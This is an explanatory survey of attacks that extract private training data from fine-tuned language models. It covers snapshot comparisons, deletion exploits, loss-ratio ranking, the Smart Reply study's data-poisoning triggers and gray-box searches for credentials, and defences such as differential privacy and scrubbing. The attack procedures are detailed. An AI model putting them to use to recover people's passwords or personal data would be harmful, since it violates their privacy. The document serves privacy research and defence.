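For a more realistic test, the researchers added messages from an online discussion group about either ice hockey or Middle East politics to the Reddit comments. Without a prefix, the search returned phrases such as "National Hockey League champions", which reveal the topic but may not be quotations. The researchers checked ten high-scoring phrases against the politics messages, and seven did not appear there word for word. An attacker can therefore identify the topic of a private collection more easily than recover its exact text.

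An attacker who knew a short prefix could recover exact phrases. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the politics messages and never in the Reddit comments. Given only "Turkey", a search that compared the two models ranked the phrase second. When the search used the later model alone, the phrase was not in the top 10,000 results, and it reached the top 100 only when the search was given the first three words. Rarer phrases needed more context. One that occurred twice and contained the word "the" ranked 3,443rd when the attacker knew four of its six words and third when the attacker knew five. Common words like "the" are about as likely in both models, so comparing the models does not help the search find them.

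Returning only the few most likely tokens from the later model weakened the attack. Differential privacy stopped the attack at epsilon values of 5 and 111, but it also made the models less accurate. They predicted the next word correctly only 12% and 13% of the time, against 23% for the ordinary model, and mainly produced the most common words. Jayaraman and colleagues later tried the snapshot attack on a model that suggests email replies.

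### Before and after a deletion

The same comparison can expose data that someone has asked a company to delete. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the most thorough way to comply is to retrain the model without that data. But anyone who kept the old model, or a record of its probabilities, can then look for text to which the new model assigns a lower probability.

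Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this on larger models. Their attack estimates the probability q that the deleted data would give to each token:

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w \,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}})$$

With w = 1, this is just the old model. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. To keep the text coherent, the attack excludes tokens to which the old model gave a very low probability. In the clinic example, the fine-tuned model takes the place of the old model. With w = 2, the score is the fine-tuned probability squared and divided by the base probability, which is 0.32 for London, 22.5 for Truro and 0.4 for Ely. A token with a large ratio scores high only if it is also reasonably likely under the fine-tuned model, so the formula picks Truro rather than Ely.

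Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a full dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start with 10% of the data removed. Their attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to recover the second half exactly. On one benchmark, comparing the old and new versions of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, raised the success rate to 22.4%, from 10.1% with the old version alone. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. With the new version alone, it was about 1% or less. The gain shrank with more passes through the data, because a model that has thoroughly memorised a text will repeat it without the comparison.

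### Ranking candidates by the change in loss

In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang and colleagues used the base model to choose among texts that the fine-tuned model had already produced. They scored each text by the loss ratio in the last column of the clinic table, computed over the whole text.

The ratio of the fine-tuned model's loss to the base model's loss was first tested on membership inference, which means deciding whether a text was in the training data. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was fine-tuned for one pass through 500 texts. At a threshold that wrongly accepted about 1% of unseen texts, the fine-tuned model's loss alone identified 5.8% of the training texts, while the ratio identified 92.6%. Dividing by the base model's loss largely removes the variation in how hard texts are for any model to predict.

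To test extraction, they fine-tuned five models on 1,000 texts from the Pile, about 660 pages, for one to four epochs (full passes through the data). They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a text, generated 20 continuations and kept the one ranked highest by loss ratio. An attempt succeeded if this continuation exactly matched the text's next 50 tokens. The table shows the success rate over 500 texts.

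| Model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama 7B Chat | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

Wang and colleagues say they recovered more than half of the fine-tuning set from every model after three epochs, but the share for Pythia 1.4B was slightly under half. They also counted a text as recovered even if the attack recovered only one 50-token passage from it, and the average text had about 440 tokens. SAFR AI Lab's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a summary by the same group, reports a share of one in seven for Llama 7B after two epochs, but that figure is for the chat version.

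The number of epochs mattered far more than the choice of model. After one epoch, the attack recovered almost nothing, although the loss ratio could identify nearly all the training texts. Loss comparisons can therefore show that a model was trained on a text long before the attack can extract it.

An attacker with a shorter prefix could still extract many of the texts. After three epochs, 62.6% of texts had at least a 10% chance per query of having their next 50 tokens produced by Llama 2 7B when it was given the first eight tokens, and 44.8% did when it was given only two. These figures are based on how often the model would produce the right text, before any ranking of its outputs. Two tokens also help identify a text more in a set of 1,000 varied texts than they would in a hospital archive where thousands of records begin the same way.

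It is unclear how much the base model contributed to the extraction rates. For Pythia 2.8B after three epochs, 64.6% of the true continuations had a probability above 0.05, making them likely to appear in 20 attempts, and the attack got 59.2% right, so the ranking lost very little. But Al Sahili and colleagues found that plain likelihood does about as well as more elaborate scores when all candidates share a prefix, and Wang and colleagues' extraction rates all come from ranking by the loss ratio. The benefit of using the base model is much better established for comparing unrelated texts.

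How well a before-and-after comparison identifies training texts also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Its score uses only tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly and measures whether fine-tuning still made the right token more likely. At a threshold that mistakes 1% of unseen texts for training texts, the score identified 99.0% of the training texts for a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 17.6% for the LoRA version. For the smallest GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%.

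### Recovering instructions and responses

Many fine-tuning sets pair each instruction with the response the model should give. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover one half of such a pair from the other. Their attacker needs the probabilities of the tokens that the fine-tuned model generates, a base model to compare it with, and all or part of either the instruction or the response. The researchers checked 14 companies that offer models through an API, and all but one provided these probabilities or planned to.

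Researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a popular set of instructions, then sent it 10,000 of them. None of its answers exactly matched the training response. When they supplied the true response up to a given point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. Some of those tokens would be easy for any model, but much of the failure to reproduce full responses came from early differences. For example, if the training response starts with a line of code and the model starts with "Here's", everything after that point differs.

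Their attack tries to correct these errors. It generates a greedy answer from the fine-tuned model and marks the tokens predicted with low confidence. At each marked token, it substitutes the second most likely token and lets the model continue, which produces a set of alternative answers. It produces a similar set from the base model. The attack then keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers. One is the most similar to the base model's answers, in case the fine-tuned model learned the pair only weakly. The other is the least similar to the fine-tuned model's other answers, in case it learned the pair very well.

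Li and colleagues tested this on 3,000 pairs from a coding set and 3,000 from a mathematics set, using CodeLlama 7B and Llama 2 7B. They also adapted the snapshot attack for comparison. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker has all of the known half of each pair.

| Target | Plain querying | Snapshot attack | Li and colleagues' attack |
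|---|---|---|---|
| Coding responses | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.676 |
| Mathematics responses | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| Coding instructions | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| Mathematics instructions | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.227 |

Instructions are harder to recover than responses because many questions have the same answer. For example, "42" could follow from "1+41" or "2+40". Recovery is also usually worse when the attacker knows less of the other half of the instruction-response pair. For mathematics responses, the score fell from 0.445 to 0.255 when the attacker had only a quarter of the instruction's sentences.

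The improvement over plain querying averages only about 10%, and text that any competent model would write in answer to the same question also raises the BLEU score. These results are therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than Wang and colleagues' exact matches. They are more relevant to companies worried about competitors copying their training sets than to people whose personal details are in the data, such as a patient's phone number. Li and colleagues trained new models on the recovered pairs, and with 9,000 mathematics examples the new model scored 12.5 on a standard test, compared with 11.0 for one trained on the results of plain querying.

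One defence is for the operator to report an inflated probability for the top token, so that the attacker can't see where the model was unsure. This leaves greedy answers unchanged, and in tests it had little effect on coding performance at most settings. The defence assumes that the operator knows the attacker's threshold, and an attacker could still estimate the true probabilities by asking for the same next token many times.

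### If the base model is unknown

This comparison requires knowing which model the company started from, which the company need not disclose. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues argue that a company without much data of its own will probably start from a well-known public model, and Wang and colleagues assume the same. The assumption is reasonable for a curious employee, who may know the starting model, but less so for an outside customer.

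Li and colleagues tested whether the attack needs the true base model as its reference. They attacked a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B using its own base model, then Gemma 7B, then ChatGLM3 6B. The BLEU scores were 0.465, 0.463 and 0.455, compared with 0.387 for plain querying. The test used only 100 queries for each model. The near-identical scores could mean that any decent model works as a reference, but they could also mean that comparing the models contributes little and most of the gain comes from trying alternative tokens.

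Membership inference depends more on having the right base model. Ilić and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and reached an AUROC of 89.5% with the true base model. The AUROC fell to 86.4% with a copy of the base model fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, 78.9% with the much smaller DistilGPT-2, and 59.1% with a model with random weights. A pretrained substitute therefore makes the attack less accurate, but still works far better than random weights. In the same experiments, taking the difference between upward and downward changes worked as well as taking their ratio (89.8% and 89.5%).

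An attacker may also be able to identify the base model a company used. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for companies that suspect others of breaking their licences. The test sends the same short random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. It then repeats the count with unrelated models in place of the possible parent. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models, the test classifies one as derived from the other.

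On more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the test's positive verdicts were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. It needs only the models' output text, so it works even when the probabilities are hidden. But the models had at most four billion parameters, the tester's list of candidates must already include the right parent, and heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance. The researchers also assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to escape detection. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption in its test for models that return only text. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) considers suspect models with and without visible probabilities.

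An attacker who has identified the base model still needs probabilities from the fine-tuned model to compare the two. An attacker who has those probabilities but no base model can instead use a score that does not need one, which researchers have tried on medical and legal chat models.

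## Smart Reply: the same model attacked with and without its probabilities

Most extraction studies give the attacker only one kind of access, so it is hard to tell how much the probabilities help. Jayaraman and colleagues attacked the same fine-tuned models with each kind of access, using the same planted secrets and the same number of queries. The models suggested short replies to messages, as many email programs do. In 20 queries to a fine-tuned GPT-2, the attacker who saw only the replies recovered about 22 of 100 planted email names and 17 of 100 login credentials. The attacker who also had the probabilities and the base model recovered 32 names and 31 credentials.

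Both attackers had also added a few specially written messages to the training data, a tactic known as poisoning. Microsoft released the study in July 2022. The researchers revised it that September and again in September 2023, when they retitled it *Combing for Credentials*. Some terms and figures changed between versions.

### From old messages to suggested replies

Google introduced one of the first large systems of this kind for its Inbox email app. The system produced complete replies that a user could send with one tap, and it handled hundreds of millions of messages a day. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reported that it assisted with 10% of all replies sent from mobile devices.

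To build a reply model today, an operator collects pairs of messages and replies from its users' conversations. It may filter out details such as names and phone numbers. It then fine-tunes a public base model on the pairs, so that the model learns how probable each reply is after a given message. When a new message arrives, the model generates several replies and the software shows the user three of them. These should differ in meaning to give the user a real choice.

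Jayaraman and colleagues studied models that write their own replies. Some other systems choose from a fixed list of replies that people have checked, so they can't reveal a password unless somebody put it on the list.

They fine-tuned two models on 100,000 message pairs from Reddit. One was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The other was Bert2Bert, which has 247 million parameters and uses one half of its network to read the message and the other half to write the reply. Each model was trained for up to ten passes through the data.

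The researchers then made 100 secrets of each type to look for and inserted them at random points in randomly chosen replies, each after a short phrase naming the type of secret. For example, a reply with an invented door code might read, "See you at noon. door code 4719 Bring the slides."

- The email names came from Hillary Clinton's published emails. The researchers kept only the part before the @ sign, because filters usually remove complete addresses.
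- The passwords came from a public list of the 10,000 most common ones.
- The login credentials combined an email name with a password, and the attacker had to recover both.
- The September 2022 revision added passphrases made of three random words, and credentials that used them.

Each secret appeared one, five or ten times, each time in a different message pair, as an email address would in real conversations. With ten copies of each, secrets of one type took up 1,000 replies, or 1% of the training data. Only exact matches counted as recovered.

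### How a contributor poisons the data

An attacker can poison a reply model without breaking into anything. If a company trains the model on its employees' emails, every employee contributes training data, and an employee with two accounts can write both halves of a conversation.

In a poisoned pair, the message is the trigger, which the attacker will send again once the model is in use, and the reply is a series of invented secrets in the same form as the real ones. Fine-tuning on this pair teaches the model to answer the trigger with strings of that form. The attacker doesn't know the real secrets, which the model learns from other people's messages.

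In the door code example, the attacker knows that colleagues write "door code" before a code, but doesn't know any of the codes. The poisoned pair trains the model to answer the trigger with a list of door codes. When the attacker later sends the trigger, the model begins such a list, and the most probable strings after the words "door code" include the codes that followed those words in other people's emails.

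More poison does not always help, because if the poisoned pair appears too often, the model memorises the attacker's invented secrets and repeats those instead of the real ones. The most effective rate was 0.005% of the training data, or about five pairs in 100,000.

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) had already used poisoning to extract six-digit numbers from language models, among other attacks. According to Jayaraman and colleagues, that attack needed a poisoning rate of 0.3%, 60 times the rate in the Smart Reply study. Its attacker also had to know or control a long passage leading up to the number. In the Smart Reply study, a secret could appear anywhere in a reply, and the attacker knew only the short phrase before it.

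The attacker must still guess that phrase correctly. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that this is realistic because some secrets arrive in messages with standard wording, such as automatic password-reset emails. They also assume that the poisoned pairs and planted secrets get past the operator's filter, and they chose both with that aim.

### Why it matters where the message ends

A reply model has to distinguish the message from its own reply, so its training text separates them with two special markers, one that ends the message and one that starts the reply.

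An email program adds these markers itself. Whatever the user types becomes part of the message, and the model starts a new reply after it. If an attacker types "door code", the model replies to it, perhaps with "What door code?". The attacker can't begin the reply and make the model finish it, so the prefix attacks in the earlier experiments do not work here. The poisoned pair gets around this by training the model to write "door code" itself.

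An attacker who can send raw text to the model can place the markers anywhere, so the text can contain the trigger, the markers and then the opening words of a reply, such as "door code". The model then predicts the first token of a code. The attacker adds a likely token, asks for the next one, and builds up the code token by token.

The final version of the study tested how much the marker's position matters. The same kind of attack recovered about one email name or about 15, depending on where the message ended.

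At each step, the gray-box attack keeps the tokens whose probability fine-tuning raised most, as in the snapshot attack of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, and then repeats the process from each one. One search can return many candidate secrets, while the black-box attacker gets three replies. The gray-box attack also bypasses the operator's decoding rule and any filter on finished replies, because it doesn't use them.

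The 2022 versions call the two kinds of access black-box and gray-box. The final version renames them after the route the attacker's query takes.

| 2022 name | 2023 name | What the attacker sends | What the attacker gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Service API | A message, whose end the software marks | Three suggested replies |
| Gray-box | Model API | Any text, including the start of a reply | The probability of every possible next token |

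The newer names make it clearer that the two attackers differ in more than access to the probabilities. The gray-box attacker can also write the start of the reply and query the base model. The experiments changed all three at once, so the gap between the two attacks measures their combined value. The test with the marker suggests that control over the start of the reply accounts for a good part of the gap. Some companies give developers this control and the probabilities through the same interface, but a company could offer one without the other.

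### What each attacker recovered

The table shows how many of 100 secrets each attack recovered from GPT-2 when each secret appeared ten times in the training data. After the first query, the attacker sent slightly altered versions of the trigger. The figures for 20 queries come from Microsoft's July 2022 report, and those for one query come from the September revision.

| Secret | Black-box, one query | Black-box, 20 queries | Gray-box, 20 queries |
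|---|---|---|---|
| Email names | 6 | 21.8 | 32 |
| Passwords | 10 | 37.0 | 32 |
| Login credentials | 2 | 17.0 | 31 |

The gray-box attack had its largest advantage over the black-box attack on the secrets that were hardest to get from the replies. It recovered nearly twice as many login credentials. A credential is longer than a password, and a black-box attacker gets nothing if the model writes one wrong token. The gray-box search follows many branches at once, so it can continue with the right token even when another token is more probable.

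Both attacks extracted passwords easily. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that this is because common passwords split into a few simple tokens. The black-box attack recovered five more passwords than the other attack, but this difference is less than twice the standard deviation between the black-box runs (2.8).

With a single query, the gray-box attack recovered 18 email names from GPT-2 and the black-box attack recovered 6. For Bert2Bert, the figures were 17 and 4, rising to 34 and 23 after 20 queries. The gray-box attack's proportional lead was therefore largest at the start, and repeated sampling narrowed it.

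Each "query" in the gray-box attack is a whole search. With the paper's settings, one search for an email name takes roughly a hundred calls to each of the two models, so 20 searches take about 2,000 calls to each. Jayaraman and colleagues contrast their one to 20 queries with the thousands that the original snapshot attack seems to need. That contrast is fair for the black-box attack, which sends only 20 messages, but much less fair for the gray-box attack.

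Comparing different types of secret within the gray-box column is also risky, because the researchers let the search run wider or longer for some types than for others. The attack recovered almost as many credentials as email names, although every credential contains an email name. In the September revision, it recovered 33 credentials with passphrases from GPT-2 and 32 email names. With equal search limits, the researchers would expect more email names than credentials.

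The published figures don't all agree. The first version on the web lists 24 email names, 34 passwords and 18 credentials for the black-box attack. Microsoft's report has newer figures in its table but keeps the older ones in parts of its text. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, which occurs because the model samples its replies at random.

The gray-box attack doesn't sample replies at random, and its results had a standard deviation of zero, so chance can't explain why its reported figures disagree. In the final version, the number of credentials is 31 in the introduction and 27 in the results. The number of passphrases is 35 in one place and 41 in another. The number of passwords is 41 in the final version and 32 in the earlier versions. The gray-box attack clearly beats the black-box attack on credentials with either figure. On passwords, it beats the black-box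 result of 37 if the figure is 41, but not if it is 32.

### Decoding, repetition and luck

The operator, not the black-box attacker, chooses how to turn probabilities into replies, and this choice had a large effect on how many passwords the attack revealed. In the September revision, the researchers tried several decoding rules on models that had seen each password ten times. With beam search, one query revealed four passwords, and 20 queries revealed 15 for GPT-2 and 18 for Bert2Bert. With random sampling, one query revealed about ten, and 20 queries revealed 37 for GPT-2 and 41 for Bert2Bert.

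Beam search returns the three most probable replies, which often differ by only a token or two, so the second and third add little. A variant called group beam search makes groups of replies differ from one another, and on average it revealed more passwords than ordinary beam search. Sampling produced the most varied replies and the most leakage. The variety that makes suggestions useful to an honest user therefore also helps an attacker. Switching to beam search would reduce the leakage, but 15 out of 100 passwords would still leak.

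Extra queries helped less and less, as some secrets came up repeatedly and others did not come up at all. The model must have been more likely to produce some secrets than others. Twenty queries return 60 replies. If each reply contained one password, drawn evenly from all 100, the attacker would expect to see about 45 different passwords, because 100 × (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) is 45.3. The actual number was 37, even though a single reply could list several passwords.

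The number of copies of each secret mattered even more than the decoding rule. When each secret appeared only once in the training data, the black-box attack recovered none in 20 queries, and the gray-box attack recovered only one email name, from GPT-2.

The model produced none of the planted passwords when each appeared only once, which also helps to rule out luck. The attacker's invented passwords came from the same public list as the planted ones, so a model that had only learned to list common passwords might have produced some of the planted ones by chance, however often each one appeared.

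Al Sahili and colleagues, by contrast, recovered a third or more of the phone numbers that appeared in just one fine-tuning email. Their test gave the model the true text before each number, which usually points to one number. In the Smart Reply study, the same short phrase came before all 100 secrets, so each was only one of 100 possible continuations. Differences in models and data may also explain some of the difference in results. A secret that appears once can therefore still be extracted, but it is much safer from an attacker who knows only what kind of secret to look for than from one who knows the surrounding text.

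The same competition may explain why exposure, the usual score for planted secrets, was a poor guide to what leaked. Jayaraman and colleagues calculated the exposure of each email name in Bert2Bert and marked the names that each attack recovered after 20 queries. Names with high exposure were not reliably recovered. Exposure compares a secret with all the strings the model never saw, so if the model has memorised most of the 100 names, most of them will score well. Which names appear in a reply depends on how they rank against each other after the trigger, which exposure does not measure. A developer who uses exposure to decide which secrets need protection could therefore pick the wrong ones.

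Poisoning made the attacks faster but was not essential. In the final version, an attack without any poisoned pairs recovered 49 email names, more than either attack in the table, but it took 1,000 queries. Keeping attackers out of the training data therefore does not stop the model from leaking it. A limit on queries would do more against attackers who have not poisoned the data than against one who has planted a trigger and can recover several email names with the first message.

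### Stopping early

The researchers tested two defences, and the one that needs less computation was to stop training earlier. After ten passes, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.5 on its training data and 48.3 on new messages, a sign that it had overfitted. It predicted new messages best after the second pass, when its perplexity on them was 43.4, so stopping there does not reduce quality. The table shows what the attacks recovered from this model with 20 queries, again with ten copies of each secret.

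| Secret | Black-box | Gray-box |
|---|---|---|
| Email names | 3.0 | 13 |
| Passwords | 22.4 | 21 |
| Login credentials | 0.8 | 2 |

Jayaraman and colleagues rightly conclude that early stopping fails as a defence, because passwords still leaked in large numbers. However, the early-stopped model leaked almost no login credentials, the most damaging type of secret. Stopping when performance on new text is best is common practice, so a careful operator would be more likely to deploy this model than the one behind the main results, which had made ten passes.

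The gray-box attacker's advantage was also larger after fewer passes. The gray-box attacker recovered about one and a half times as many email names as the black-box attacker after ten passes, and more than four times as many after two. With a single query, the gray-box attack found ten email names in the early-stopped model, while the black-box attack found none. When a model has memorised a name only weakly, the name seldom appears in a finished reply, even though fine-tuning has raised its probability. Someone who tests such a model only through the chat window could easily miss this and conclude that the model is safe.

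### Private training

The other defence was to train GPT-2 with differential privacy, which the researchers did for ten passes with an epsilon of 1, a strict setting. Neither attack recovered any email names or credentials. In a few runs an attack recovered one password, which the researchers attributed to chance, partly because one of these passwords appeared only once in the training data.

The private model had a perplexity of 59.1 on new messages. Jayaraman and colleagues compare this with the ordinary model after ten passes, which had a perplexity of 48.3, so the private model's was 22% higher. It was 36% higher than that of the early-stopped model, which an operator would otherwise use. The private model's perplexity on its training data was 69.2, so it predicted those messages no better than new ones, as one would expect from a model that has memorised very little.

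The researchers found the private model's replies natural and correct, but their examples suggest that the replies were less informative than the ordinary model's. Asked about the weather, the ordinary model suggested replies such as "Pretty good, sunny with a bit of rain." The private model suggested "I don't know." and, twice, "I'm not sure." Three examples don't prove much, and higher perplexity doesn't necessarily make replies bland. But Smart Reply is meant to save people typing, so it has little value if most of its suggestions avoid the question.

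To see where the protection would fail, the researchers also trained a model with an epsilon of 100, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless in practice. They raised the number of poisoned pairs to 100 and put between 100 and 1,000 copies of each secret in the data. At 1,000 copies each, the copies of one type of secret total 100,000, as many as the message pairs in the whole training set.

Even then, leakage was limited. With 1,000 copies of each password, the black-box attack recovered eight passwords with one query and up to 27 with 20 queries. It also recovered about four email names. The gray-box attack recovered nine passwords with one query and did not improve with more. Neither attack recovered any passphrases or credentials. Jayaraman and colleagues suspect this is because private training caps each example's influence before adding noise. The cap weakens the effect of unusual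 text even when there is little noise.

These results are better than the guarantee ensures. The guarantee covers a single message pair and is much weaker for a secret that ten pairs share, so a different attack might succeed even though the two tested here failed.

### From GPT-2 to larger models

GPT-2 and Bert2Bert are tiny by current standards, and the test conditions were artificial. The test used Reddit comments rather than work emails. The same phrase introduced every secret of a type, though real people are less consistent. The passwords were among the most common in the world. The email addresses lacked their domains, which made them shorter and easier to reproduce, but also less useful to a thief. Most of these simplifications help the attacker, but the small size of the models probably makes extraction harder, since larger models in the same family usually memorise more.

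Furukawa and Oprea (2026) show in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that poisoning by a contributor also works on larger models. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,040 questions and answers about mathematics or coding. The attacker contributed some of the examples, saw only the text the model generated and did not know the base model. The attacker tried to recover other contributors' questions.

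The poisoned examples taught the model to respond to a topic with a question about it. The attacker then asked for questions on about 400 topics. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that the model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for Qwen 2.5 14B on a mathematics set, and from 1.90% to 5.85% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set that mixed mathematics and coding. The gain varied considerably between models and datasets. With 100 poisoned examples, the share rose from 1.21% to 5.53% for Mistral Nemo 12B on the mixed set, but only from 2.31% to 2.77% for Llama on the mathematics set.

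This attack takes considerably more resources than the one on Smart Reply. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 2% of the training data, and the attacker collected about 40,000 outputs. It also recovers exam-style questions rather than credentials, and a near match can give away a question but is useless for a password. The basic idea of training a model to answer a harmless-looking request with other people's data still carries over.

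Filters did not catch most of the poison. Furukawa and Oprea tried three programs that look for unusual text, running each on the questions, the answers and both together, and also asked a language model to judge the examples. Half of these ten tests found no poisoned examples. The most accurate one found 39%, and nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were harmless. The poisoned examples are hard to spot because they look like ordinary questions on the right subject. A reply made of a list of passwords, as in the Smart Reply study, would probably stand out more, but nobody tested these filters on it.

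*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Smart Reply study because its attack targets short secrets. The researchers planted simulated social security and credit card numbers in the training data of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The attacker knows what a victim's record looks like but not the number in it, and poisons the training data with similar records containing wrong numbers. These records are written so that training makes the model less likely to produce the wrong numbers, so the right one stands out. Without poisoning, at most 15% of the secrets had at least a one in ten chance of appearing in response to a given query. With poisoning, an attacker who could only contribute data recovered up to 86% of the secrets.

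That attacker needs about 100 poisoned records for each secret and a stand-in model with the same architecture as the target. Training also took 20 passes through the data, twice as many as in the Smart Reply study. This makes the attack better suited to targeting one chosen victim than to collecting whatever passwords a company's emails contain.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested private training. It stopped the models from writing out the secrets, but an attacker who could read a model's loss on any string could still find the right number by testing candidates and looking for one whose loss was clearly lower than that of similar numbers. The researchers call this a black-box attack, although it needs the same information as a gray-box one. They report that it worked at privacy settings that left the models usable, and that adding enough noise to stop it seriously damaged the models'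 performance. The gray-box attack on Smart Reply had failed against private training, but it built its candidates token by token and never tried ranking complete ones.

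## Which prefixes bring out email addresses and names

An attacker who can't add anything to the training data can still choose the prefix. The options range from giving no prefix and collecting whatever the model writes to giving the exact words that come before a secret in the training data, if the attacker already has them. Lukas and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge on GPT-2 models with between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on European Court of Human Rights cases, the Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers such as dentists. Automatic taggers marked the names, places and other personal data in each dataset.

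### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

In the extraction test, each model wrote 15,000 texts without a prefix, about four million tokens in all. The 774-million-parameter model fine-tuned on court cases produced 23% of the personal items in its training data. About 30% of the distinct items it wrote were real, down from 50% after the first 500,000 tokens. Common items turn up early, while later texts add more and more invented ones, so an attacker who stops sooner gets a shorter but more reliable list.

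In the reconstruction test, the attacker has a sentence with a name removed, such as this invented example: "The applicant, ____, left Kraków with her son Piotr." A model that writes from left to right can't use the words after the gap to guess the name, so the attack has the model generate 64 candidates from the words before it. The attack then puts each candidate into the sentence and picks the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity. In this example, "Anna Nowak" fits the words after the gap better than "James Cole" does.

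The words after the gap helped a great deal. On court cases, the attack found the right name 18.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for an older method that continues the text before the gap with greedy decoding. For one model fine-tuned on emails, the rate rose from 0.7% to 7.3%. Emails usually name the recipient near the top, where little text comes before the name.

The inference test uses the same ranking, but the attacker starts with a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one. The table gives results for the smallest model (124 million parameters) and the one with 774 million.

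| Fine-tuning data | Extraction, small model | Extraction, larger model | Reconstruction, small model | Reconstruction, larger model | Inference, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 9.4% | 23.0% | 2.3% | 18.3% | 70.1% |
| Emails | 6.3% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 50.5% |
| Health reviews | 11.3% | 13.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

Random guessing would score 1% on inference, so the model had learned which names belong in which sentences. Inference is easier than reconstruction mainly because the attacker doesn't have to come up with the name. In the reconstruction test on emails, the attack picked the right name about 70% of the time when it was among the 64 candidates the model generated, but often it wasn't among them.

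Larger models usually leaked more, although the largest GPT-2 reconstructed fewer names from court cases (13.1%) than the next largest. An item that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, and some items leaked after appearing only once.

The extraction test needs only the generated text, but reconstruction and inference also need the token probabilities, because they rank candidates by perplexity.

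### What scrubbing and private training left behind

Lukas and colleagues then tried two defences, scrubbing (replacing every tagged item with a blank before training) and training with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8. The table shows the results for the 774-million-parameter model on court cases.

| Test | No defence | Private training | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 23% | 3% | 0% |
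| Reconstruction | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Inference | 70% | 8% | 1% |

Private training protected the health reviews less well. The private model still produced 6.5% of their personal items, about half as many as the ordinary model. Some of these may be chance matches, because a model that has only learned to write like a reviewer will still mention names, and some of those will also be in the reviews. No item that occurred just once leaked from a private model.

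The zeros for scrubbing may understate the leakage, because the researchers used the same taggers to remove personal data and to look for it in the output. A name that the taggers missed could stay in the training data and leak without being counted. The researchers cite a test in which a tagger of this kind found between 77% and 93% of the personal data, depending on its training. Scrubbing also did little to hide which sentences the model had trained on. Membership inference scored an AUROC of 0.82 against the scrubbed model, compared with 0.96 against the ordinary model and about 0.5, no better than guessing, against the private model.

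*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) counted leaks by checking the output against a list of known addresses instead of using a tagger, and its results are much less reassuring. It attacked two versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama model, one fine-tuned on the Enron emails and one on a scrubbed copy. With 256 queries per person and the original text before each address, it recovered 60.4% of addresses from the ordinary version and 34.4% from the scrubbed one. With only the person's name, the rates were 30.2% and 17.2%. The addresses recovered from the scrubbed version can't all be attributed to scrubbing failures, because Llama may have seen some of them before fine-tuning or guessed them from the names.

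Both defences made the model less accurate. On new text from court cases, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 9, the private model 14 and the scrubbed model 16. Masking the personal data in the ordinary model's output also raised its perplexity to 14.

### Choosing prompts with a stand-in model

An attacker who knows nothing about the people in the data can still look for prefixes that make a model write personal data of any kind. Testing thousands of prefixes on the target model would take too many queries, so Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Private Investigator*, instead test them on a public model whose training data the attacker knows. They assume that a prefix that works on one model will often work on another.

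The attack first tries very short prompts on the stand-in and counts how many real addresses, phone numbers or names from the stand-in's training data each one brings out. It keeps 20 productive prompts, chosen because they put the stand-in into very different internal states, so that they don't all lead to the same kind of text. It then uses them on the target in rounds. After each round, it favours prompts that it has used less often and prompts whose results have had low perplexity, a sign of memorisation. The full attack is gray-box because the perplexity scores require the target's token probabilities, although the paper calls it black-box.

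Keum and colleagues tested four models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, and generated 200,000 texts with each method on each model. The table shows how many of the 75,307 email addresses in the Enron training set each method found. The earlier methods are extraction without a prefix, from Lukas and colleagues, and the three ways of generating text that Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-2.

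| Fine-tuned model | Lukas and colleagues' method | Best earlier method | Prompts chosen with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,984 | 2,427 | 2,475 |
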